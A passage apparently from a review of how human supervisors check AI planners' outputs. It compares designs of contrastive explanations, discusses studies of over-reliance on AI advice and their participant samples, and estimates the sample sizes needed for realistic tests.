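| Design | Who chooses the foil | What the supervisor can rely on | What can still go wrong |
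|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted foil | The program | The stated differences, if correct | Both options may be bad |
| Log search | The user, but the program picks the stored plan | The logged event | The agent's belief may have been false |
| Model restriction with a validator | The supervisor | The hypothetical plan is valid and its metric is correct | A better plan with the foil may exist |
| Model restriction with a lower bound | The supervisor | No plan with the foil can beat the bound | The planning model may be wrong |
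| Minimal conflict | The supervisor | No plan can meet all the listed requirements | The planning model may be wrong |

Only the last two fully answer the objection, and only within the planning model. A supervisor can also propose a weak foil by accident. An interface could reduce this risk by also showing the best plan it can find that differs substantially from both the planner's plan and the supervisor's foil.

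The interface should show the results of these checks in detail. People who tried *U-Define* (2026), a system for setting rules for a language model's plans, saw an overall rating of each plan. Some plans received high ratings despite breaking several strict rules, and users began to doubt the rating. The paper recommends listing exactly which rules a plan keeps or breaks.

### Who took part, and in what conditions

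Much of this evidence comes from people recruited online who judged one case at a time. Studies with planners tend to be small: the warehouse interface had 20 users, the CE-MRS study 22 and the maritime study four. The larger study of a conversational planner had 131 participants, but Fouilhé and colleagues kept only those who had used the explanations at least once, so its results don't include supervisors who ignore them.

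Studies with lay participants may overstate how much experts over-rely on AI. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared decisions about tutoring made by tutors and by people recruited online. When the AI was wrong and showed only its answer, the tutors also went wrong 66% of the time and the online recruits 76%. When people saw the AI's reasoning without its other aids, the two groups didn't differ significantly. Expertise therefore offers some protection against wrong advice, but perhaps less when the advice comes with a plausible reason.

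None of these experiments tested contrastive explanations with one person supervising many units under time pressure. The aircraft simulation by Cummings and Mitchell did put supervisors in that situation, but it compared schedule displays rather than contrastive explanations. A supervisor with a queue of waiting units has less time to question a plausible answer, so over-reliance could be worse than in the experiments. Explanations might also help more in that situation, if they help the supervisor find the one plan that needs attention.

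A realistic test would require supervisors to judge many plans, because bad plans are rare when a planner works well. To detect a fall from 58% to 48% in the share of bad plans that supervisors accept, researchers would need about 390 decisions about bad plans in each group, even if every decision were independent. This assumes the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. If one plan in twenty were bad, each group would have to judge almost 8,000 plans.

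Experimenters avoid this by including many more errors, as in the studies where half of the answers or plans were wrong. That makes the experiment practical, but participants soon learn to expect mistakes and may be more suspicious than a supervisor whose planner is nearly always right.
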